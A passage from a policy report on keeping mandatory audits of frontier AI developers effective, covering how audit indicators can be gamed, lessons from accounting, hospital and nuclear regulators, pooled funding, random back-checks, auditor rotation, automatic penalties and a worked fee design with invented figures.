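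| Audit price against cost | Lower the cost estimate, or pay the auditor through another contract | Regulator, with an independent cost estimate |
| Senior technical staff | Give juniors senior titles, or abolish vacant posts | Audit body, using fixed definitions |
| Exemptions and reduced scope | Narrow the standard audit so that nobody needs an exemption | Regulator, with the reason for each one |
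| Years with the same team | Change the lead auditor's name but keep the team | Public register of auditors |
| Results near the passing mark | Move false results further from the mark | Researchers with access to the raw results |
| Gap with back-checks | Warn auditors, or repeat only easy audits | Independent team that does the back-checks |
| Findings with consequences | Count a promise as a fix, or report only easy problems | Regulator, after verifying the fixes |
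| Oldest open finding | Close a finding and reopen it under a new number | Regulator, in a public log |
| Redactions and delay | Leave sensitive findings out of the first draft | Evaluator |
| Internal use before audit | Describe internal use as testing | Developer, with the auditor checking access logs |
| Checks completed on time | Change the due date, or count attempted visits | Regulator, with review by a public audit office |
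| Audits without a conclusion | Issue a vague favorable opinion instead | Regulator, with the full list of opinions |
| Harm after a clean audit | Blame the user, or don't report the incident | Incident investigator separate from the auditor |

Pairing indicators makes them harder to game, because manipulating one can show up in the other. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) would have required many audit firms to publish figures on eight subjects, including workload, training, experience and staff retention. A firm could reduce its managers' workload by giving their tasks to juniors, but its figure for senior involvement would then get worse. The PCAOB expected that a firm might add useless training hours or turn away risky clients to protect its record. An AI auditor could similarly protect its figures by avoiding the most dangerous developer, so the regulator should also publish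 which developers had trouble finding an auditor.

Accounting firms objected that readers would misunderstand such figures and that small firms would struggle with the cost. The PCAOB withdrew the rules on February 11, 2025, less than three months after adopting them (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). It kept the project on its agenda but wanted the SEC's new leadership to support any final version, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). A regulator that needs its superiors' approval to publish such figures may therefore drop the plan before publishing any.

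A change of definition can make a trend unreadable even when nobody is trying to mislead. The share of GAO's past recommendations that agencies had implemented fell from 75 percent in 2023 to 70 percent in 2024, then rose to 77 percent in 2025. But in 2025 GAO started allowing five years for implementation instead of four, so the increase doesn't show that agencies became more responsive. GAO disclosed the change and gave a reasonable explanation, that agencies need longer to solve complex problems. Publishing both the four-year and five-year figures for a few years would have kept the trend readable.

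The way CMS measures hospital accreditors is changing too. Under a rule that CMS (2026) issued in June, government observers will watch accreditors at work instead of repeating their surveys, and CMS will calculate a new "process disparity rate". The American Hospital Association describes the change as a way to reduce the burden on hospitals, which no longer have to go through a second survey. Observers can also see how an accreditor works, and accreditors that do badly will have to file public correction plans. However, people who know they are being watched may work more carefully than usual. *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*, by the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, says CMS expects to do fewer of these checks than under the old system.

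Regulators also have to publish figures in time for them to be useful. CMS did 373 repeat surveys in 2016 and 315 in 2019, then 143 in the five months before the pandemic stopped them and none in fiscal year 2021. The 143 was close to the normal pace, so the pandemic explains most of the drop. But CMS did not publish the report for fiscal year 2021 until September 2025. An AI regulator could avoid such a delay by updating a public table every quarter, even when the full report is late. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of the number and quality of audits, which would give the public a second source.

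### Why there is no tested threshold for AI

Nobody yet knows what level of a warning sign, such as exemptions in 20 percent of audits, means that an AI audit regime is in trouble. To test such a threshold, researchers would have to choose it in advance, apply it to many regimes and see which ones later failed. AI audit mandates are too few and too new for that. Older fields offer little to copy. MDRAN's *Regulatory Faultlines* (2025), a policy brief published by the University of Melbourne's law school, calls measures of regulators' effectiveness immature and says they often count outputs instead of outcomes. ANZSOG's *The fatal flaws that stop regulators from succeeding* says there is no universally accepted framework for assessing regulators.

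A warning threshold that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 regimes are weakening, and that a threshold flags eight of them but also flags 18 of the 90 healthy ones. Only eight of the 26 alarms, or 31 percent, would be real. Removing a healthy regime's leaders or cutting its budget in response to a false alarm could weaken it.

Rates are also hard to interpret because there are so few frontier developers. If a law covered six companies, one exemption would raise the yearly exemption rate by 17 percentage points. People can also dispute what a bad score means, as they have with the PCAOB's deficiency rates. NACD, an association of company directors, argues that no single number can capture audit quality.

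For now, the most defensible approach is to compare a regime with its own past and investigate large changes, especially when several indicators worsen together. If exemptions and departures both rise, the regulator could order extra back-checks before deciding that anything is wrong. Regulators should record figures from the first year, before anyone knows which ones will matter, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline once the old reports are gone.

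## Design features that could keep AI audits working

Legislators can prevent some kinds of decay by specifying in an audit law who picks the auditor, who pays, and what happens if nobody acts on a finding. Hardly anyone has tried these features on AI developers, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields, and a few features have little support beyond sensible reasoning.

### Proposals for an audit system

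Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles for auditing frontier developers. An audit should:

- cover misuse, unintended behavior, security and wider social harms;
- examine the whole company as well as its models;
- state how much assurance it provides;
- have deep but secure access;
- stay current as systems change;
- come from independent experts;
- follow rigorous methods that another auditor could repeat;
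- report its results clearly.

These principles describe what makes an audit good more than what kind of institution would keep it good. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the auditee pay.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Optional participation is a weakness, because a company that disliked its auditor could presumably leave. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues would make payment compulsory in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). They also want audits of AI in ordinary use, such as tutoring software in schools, and think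 current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audit regimes in nine high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated. Frontier AI fits that description, so Stein and colleagues recommend that governments run the most sensitive model tests and private auditors handle most security and governance checks under public supervision. This could require hundreds of public employees in a large jurisdiction. The study did not measure how well the audit regimes worked.

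Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI companies accountable. They put more emphasis on access for outsiders the company did not hire and on what happens after the audit. The proposals are mostly compatible but differ on whether companies may opt out and how much testing the government should do itself.

### Assigned auditors and a common pool

A company that picks its auditor can reward leniency with another contract. Under a pooled system, every developer would pay into a fund, and an administrator would assign a qualified auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not choose a replacement. The fund would pay auditors for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

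Having a central administrator assign and pay auditors is the feature with the best evidence behind it. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate under a package of reforms that included random assignment and central payment. The main drawback is that the administrator must understand the work well enough to match auditors to developers.

Supporters of an open market object that assigning auditors removes competition. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competing verifiers would produce a "race to the top". That could happen if buyers wanted the most thorough audit, but before the 2008 financial crisis banks shopped around for the credit-rating agency that would give their securities the best rating. Kalkar and colleagues would keep some competition by having auditors bid to the fund, which would consider technical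 quality and past performance before price.

A voluntary pool would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests having an independent nonprofit run one, partly because competitors who pool money can raise antitrust concerns. But companies can stop contributing. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, yet the board still depends on the company for further money.

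### A levy that grows with the work

Gujarat's regulator and the FDA both fell behind as the number of sites they oversaw rose. A levy on each model, with a higher rate for larger models, would make an AI auditor's budget grow with its workload. The law should make developers pay in advance and let the fund keep a reserve, so that a late payment or a government shutdown doesn't stop the audits.

Levies can last for decades, and American drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's review of their products since 1992. But a levy doesn't protect the budget if officials can still cap spending, as the SEC can with the audit board it oversees. Setting the budget by a formula in the law would protect it better than an annual decision.

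Companies could also split, merge or relabel models to pay less. Brundage and colleagues note that the computing power used in a model's initial training has become a poorer guide to its capabilities, because developers now use much more in later training and when running the model. The fund should therefore count computing power from all three stages, and a technical panel should review the formula each year. Developers would still find ways to lower their bills, but saving a few million dollars is probably not worth redesigning a frontier model.

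### Pay that can compete for experts

An overseer that can't match industry salaries will train people who then leave for the industry. Legal permission to pay more doesn't solve this on its own. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. A 2024 law had given the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. By July 2026, the agency had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used the other two powers.

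A private or nonprofit audit body could avoid government salary caps, which is one reason Kalkar and colleagues give for keeping oversight partly outside government. The effects of losing experienced staff are well documented, but there is no comparable test of how much extra pay would keep AI auditors. Taxpayers may also resent high salaries, though funding them through a levy on developers would answer part of that complaint. The audit body only needs to keep enough senior people that a few departures don't stop an audit, so it doesn't have to match every outside offer.

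### Random back-checks

Back-checks address pro forma audits. The team doing them would need the same access as the original auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would check a random sample of audits, plus any that had especially high stakes or drew credible complaints. They also suggest slipping test cases into auditors' normal work. For example, the fund could give an auditor a model with a planted flaw and see whether the auditor finds it.

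The evidence is fairly strong that back-checks reveal bad audits, but somewhat weaker that they improve later ones, because the Gujarat trial introduced several changes together. Back-checks also cost money and make developers repeat some tests. The harder objection is that two honest AI auditors can get different results, particularly if the model changes between tests. Developers should therefore keep an exact copy of each audited model, and auditors should record their methods before they start. A single disagreement would then lead to a closer look, and an auditor could lose future work if disagreements were repeated.

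Funding for back-checks needs legal protection, because Gujarat kept assigning auditors but dropped the back-checks. Kalkar and colleagues propose a reserve to fund repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditors could block.

### Rotation and the nuclear example

American nuclear regulation is a long-running test of placing outside inspectors inside the companies they check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, limits how long each can stay at one site, and has them inspect other plants to keep them objective.

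In September 2025 the limit rose from seven years to ten. Safford (2025), the NRC's secretary, recorded in *Staff Requirements* that the agency made the change because it was still struggling to fill the posts. The old limit had discouraged people from taking the job. Hanson (2025), a commissioner who voted for the change, pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that residents live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years.

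The arrangement still exists in 2026, but the NRC is cutting back the inspections around it. NRC staff estimated that an overhaul would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. In its decision on the overhaul, the NRC made a major yearly engineering inspection happen only every three years. ANS's *NRC adopts ROP updates* confirms that plants will keep their two resident inspectors, but reports that new rules will produce fewer findings of very low safety significance. A later fall in such findings will therefore be weak evidence that plants have become safer.

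These cuts could be justified. The NRC (2026) argues that decades of good performance show very low risks in some areas, and its staff reviewed inspection findings and accident data before the Commission approved the changes. But the NRC had already told inspectors in 2025 to take the minimum number of samples, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency was also losing staff, which makes it harder to tell whether the cuts were based on low risk or a lack of staff.

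In its 2025 self-assessment, the NRC gave itself the worst rating for completing inspections and for the objectivity of its resident inspectors, which it measures by their experience elsewhere. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes both ratings to a government shutdown and expects them to recover in 2026. That explanation is plausible and can be checked against the next ratings.

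AI audits should rotate team members at different times rather than replace the whole team at once. If a ten-person team replaced two members a year, each would serve five years and eight of the ten would always know the company. The evidence for any particular limit on how long auditors serve is weak, since FDA's device inspections suggest only that familiarity causes problems. Because there are only a few qualified teams, even this much rotation would lose some expertise. Overlapping terms limit that loss, and departing members could move to another developer's audit, where much of their knowledge would still be useful.

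### Automatic consequences and deadlines

Supervisors in Udaipur quietly excused absent nurses until the penalties no longer mattered. An AI law could make this harder by making consequences automatic. If a developer had not fixed a serious problem after 90 days, it could not release a stronger model or use one more widely inside the company. An official could lift the restriction only by publishing a signed explanation, and the waiver would expire.

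The evidence for this feature is indirect. Nobody seems to have tested public waivers, and officials can ignore a duty to give reasons, as the dismissal of the inspectors general showed. The main drawback is that a mistaken finding could delay a useful product. A second team should therefore confirm any finding that would trigger a restriction, and the first restriction should cover only new models or uses.

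Audit deadlines also need a rule for what happens when they are missed. England cleared its overdue council audits largely by accepting opinions that gave no assurance. Kalkar and colleagues would let auditors report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. A good rule would also depend on who caused the delay. If the developer did, it would have to delay new releases. If the auditor did, a reserve team would take over and the developer could keep using models it had already released. Each side would blame the other, so both should log requests and replies in a shared record.

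Appeals can also reward delay, as they did for mining companies. Kalkar and colleagues say leading AI laboratories release a model about every two months, so a developer could release six models during a year-long appeal. Restrictions should stay in force during an appeal, with a decision due within 30 days.

This would sometimes punish a company that turned out to be right. A panel could reduce the harm by suspending a restriction before ruling on the appeal if the company would probably win and the suspension posed little danger. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before a report is final, which should prevent some appeals.

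### The right to publish and a second overseer

An auditor is easy to sideline if it can't publish or if an official can dismiss it at will. A law could let the auditor publish its conclusions, describe what the company removed from the public version, and say whether the removals affect those conclusions. The regulator would get the full report. Security details would stay secret, so readers would still have to take some conclusions on trust.

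A rule protecting overseers from dismissal needs a remedy for when it is broken, since the inspectors general won a favorable ruling but did not get their jobs back. The Federation of American Scientists cites recent Supreme Court decisions limiting the independence of US federal agencies as a reason to have accredited private bodies do much of the work. One model for these bodies' contracts is Meta's Oversight Board, where independent trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. Officials could fairly object that nobody should have a job for life, but a fixed term, with removal for misconduct or incompetence, would meet most of that concern.

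A second overseer makes it harder for a company to win over everyone who matters. Moss and Carpenter describe economic models in which dividing information among regulators raises the cost of collusion. It also gives the public another chance to learn about a problem. If overseers A and B miss a problem with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

chance that both miss it = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

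If two overseers each miss 20 percent of problems independently, 4 percent of problems will get past both, but that rises to 12 percent if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. Two overseers who rely on the same AI tools would have a similar problem.

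Moss and Carpenter also report the best objection to a second overseer: splitting scarce experts between two bodies could leave both dependent on the industry. The second overseer should therefore be small. It could run the back-checks and review waivers without repeating every audit.

### New models and worn-out standards

An annual audit can miss a model that the developer trains, uses internally and replaces within the year. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic checks of things that change slowly, such as management, with reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that first internal use should also trigger a review. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. That would help, but it could still miss several models.

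The main argument for event triggers is that AI changes quickly. These triggers would create a lot of work, since five developers that each released a model every two months would need 30 reviews a year. To limit this work, most models could get a short review, with a longer one if something looked wrong. Experts also disagree about how large a change should trigger a review. A developer could divide one large update into several small ones, so the rule should measure the total change since the last audit.

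Audit standards need their own review schedule, since a test that was hard last year may be too easy now. A standards body could set each test to expire after a year unless the body found new evidence that the test still worked. Regular review is politically risky because it gives industry repeated chances to ask for weaker standards. Requiring auditors to use the old and new tests side by side for one cycle would show whether a revision had made passing easier. This comparison takes extra testing time, and there is little evidence yet on how often to do it.

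### Which reforms survive

Political scientist Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (Princeton University Press) examines what happened after reforms became law in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. He found that the reforms that lasted had broken up the old political arrangements around a policy. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that these reforms were meant to benefit the general public and had no powerful groups behind them.

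Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that lasting policies win supporters who have a stake in them and lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. Policies are in more danger if their benefits are spread thinly while their costs fall heavily on a few groups, as is the case with AI audits. Insurers, business customers and government buyers could come to defend audits if they relied on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into government purchasing rules.

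Patashnik also cited research that programs are, on average, most vulnerable in their first decade, but older overseers can still be at risk. The PCAOB, for example, was more than 20 years old when the House voted to abolish it. A law can also survive but lose important parts. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, has survived without several provisions meant to control costs. Legislators should therefore give extra protection to the parts that a later government would find easiest to drop.

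### The case against relying on evaluations

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction think evaluations are the wrong foundation for oversight. A test can't prevent harm unless a law stops the company when its model fails, and they argue that testing has drawn money and talent away from campaigns for such a law. They also think evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a developer can carry on until an outsider finds a danger, even though evaluators admit they can't show that a system is safe. Evaluators also depend on companies for access and often share their social circles, which may keep them quiet about problems, and people may take their silence as reassurance.

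Much of this objection is right about voluntary testing, but it is weaker against a mandatory regime, because legislators can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. American drug regulation developed in stages, and a regulator was already in place when Congress strengthened the rules in 1962. A law can also shift the burden of proof by making a developer delay a model's release until it provides enough evidence. Illinois has made audits mandatory but does not appear to make release depend on passing one, so it answers only part of the objection.

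Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a central fund would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but it would not prevent friendships between auditors and company staff. The lack of reliable tests is a more serious problem. Without one, an honest auditor should report that the evidence is insufficient, and the default should be to wait. Even a complete halt, which some critics want, would require inspectors to check that companies had stopped.

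A mandate could also entrench bad audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that if demand for audits exceeded what qualified people could do, auditors would be encouraged to churn out poor ones. Small developers might give up on a product because they couldn't afford the audit, and small auditors might avoid risky clients for fear of lawsuits. Large companies would then have less competition. A law could reduce these risks by starting with the largest developers, giving grants to new auditors and protecting auditors who work in good faith. It should not protect careless auditors, because then nobody might be liable for the harm they missed.

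### A worked design for five developers

This example uses invented figures. Five developers each pay a fixed $5 million, plus $1.5 million per model point. A frontier model counts as one point, or two if it is in the largest size class. Models that only a developer's own staff use count too.

| Developer | Model points | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $20 million |
| B | 8 | $17 million |
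| C | 6 | $14 million |
| D | 4 | $11 million |
| E | 2 | $8 million |
| **Total** | **30** | **$70 million** |

If the number of points rose by half, the fund would receive $92.5 million without a new vote. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest fee in the table would be 1.6 percent of revenue.

The fund spends $49 million on 70 auditors, at $700,000 each including overheads, $12 million on computing and $4 million on administration, and saves $5 million. A team of ten audits each developer, a separate team of ten does the back-checks, and ten people stay in reserve for new models and incidents. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialized bodies, so hiring 70 could take several years. The fund might have to start with the most dangerous models.

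The reserve team has about 250 working days a year, so thirty new models would leave it roughly eight days for each. It should plan on six days per model to avoid the long queues that form near full capacity. It should pass anything worrying to the developer's main team.

Each January, two members of every main team leave, and the fund replaces them by lottery from qualified people without conflicts of interest. One organization is responsible for each team's work, and no organization leads at the same developer for more than five years. The back-check team must come from a different organization.

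Each audit has 20 parts, and the back-check team repeats four at random. Suppose an auditor did five parts badly and a repeat would always reveal it. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17) = 72%

If the auditor did the same thing the next year, it would have a 92 percent chance of being caught at least once over the two years. Real back-checks would miss some bad work, so the true chances would be lower.

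| Step | Limit | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer objects to an auditor | 10 days | The assignment stands |
| Developer answers an access request | 10 days | That part of the audit counts as failed |
| Auditor delivers the report | October 31 | The reserve team takes over, and new models wait |
| Auditor publishes its conclusions | 30 days after delivery | The fund publishes them, with agreed security redactions |
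| Developer fixes a serious, confirmed problem | 90 days after delivery | It can't release a stronger model or widen internal use |
| Official waives a restriction | 60 days | The waiver expires and the restriction returns |
| Panel decides an appeal | 30 days | The restriction stays in force |

A government looking for savings would probably start with the back-checks. They cost $7 million, a tenth of the budget, and few auditors or developers would miss them. The law should therefore say that an audit without back-checks does not count. Developers would then have a reason to defend the funding, because without it they would have to wait to release new models.
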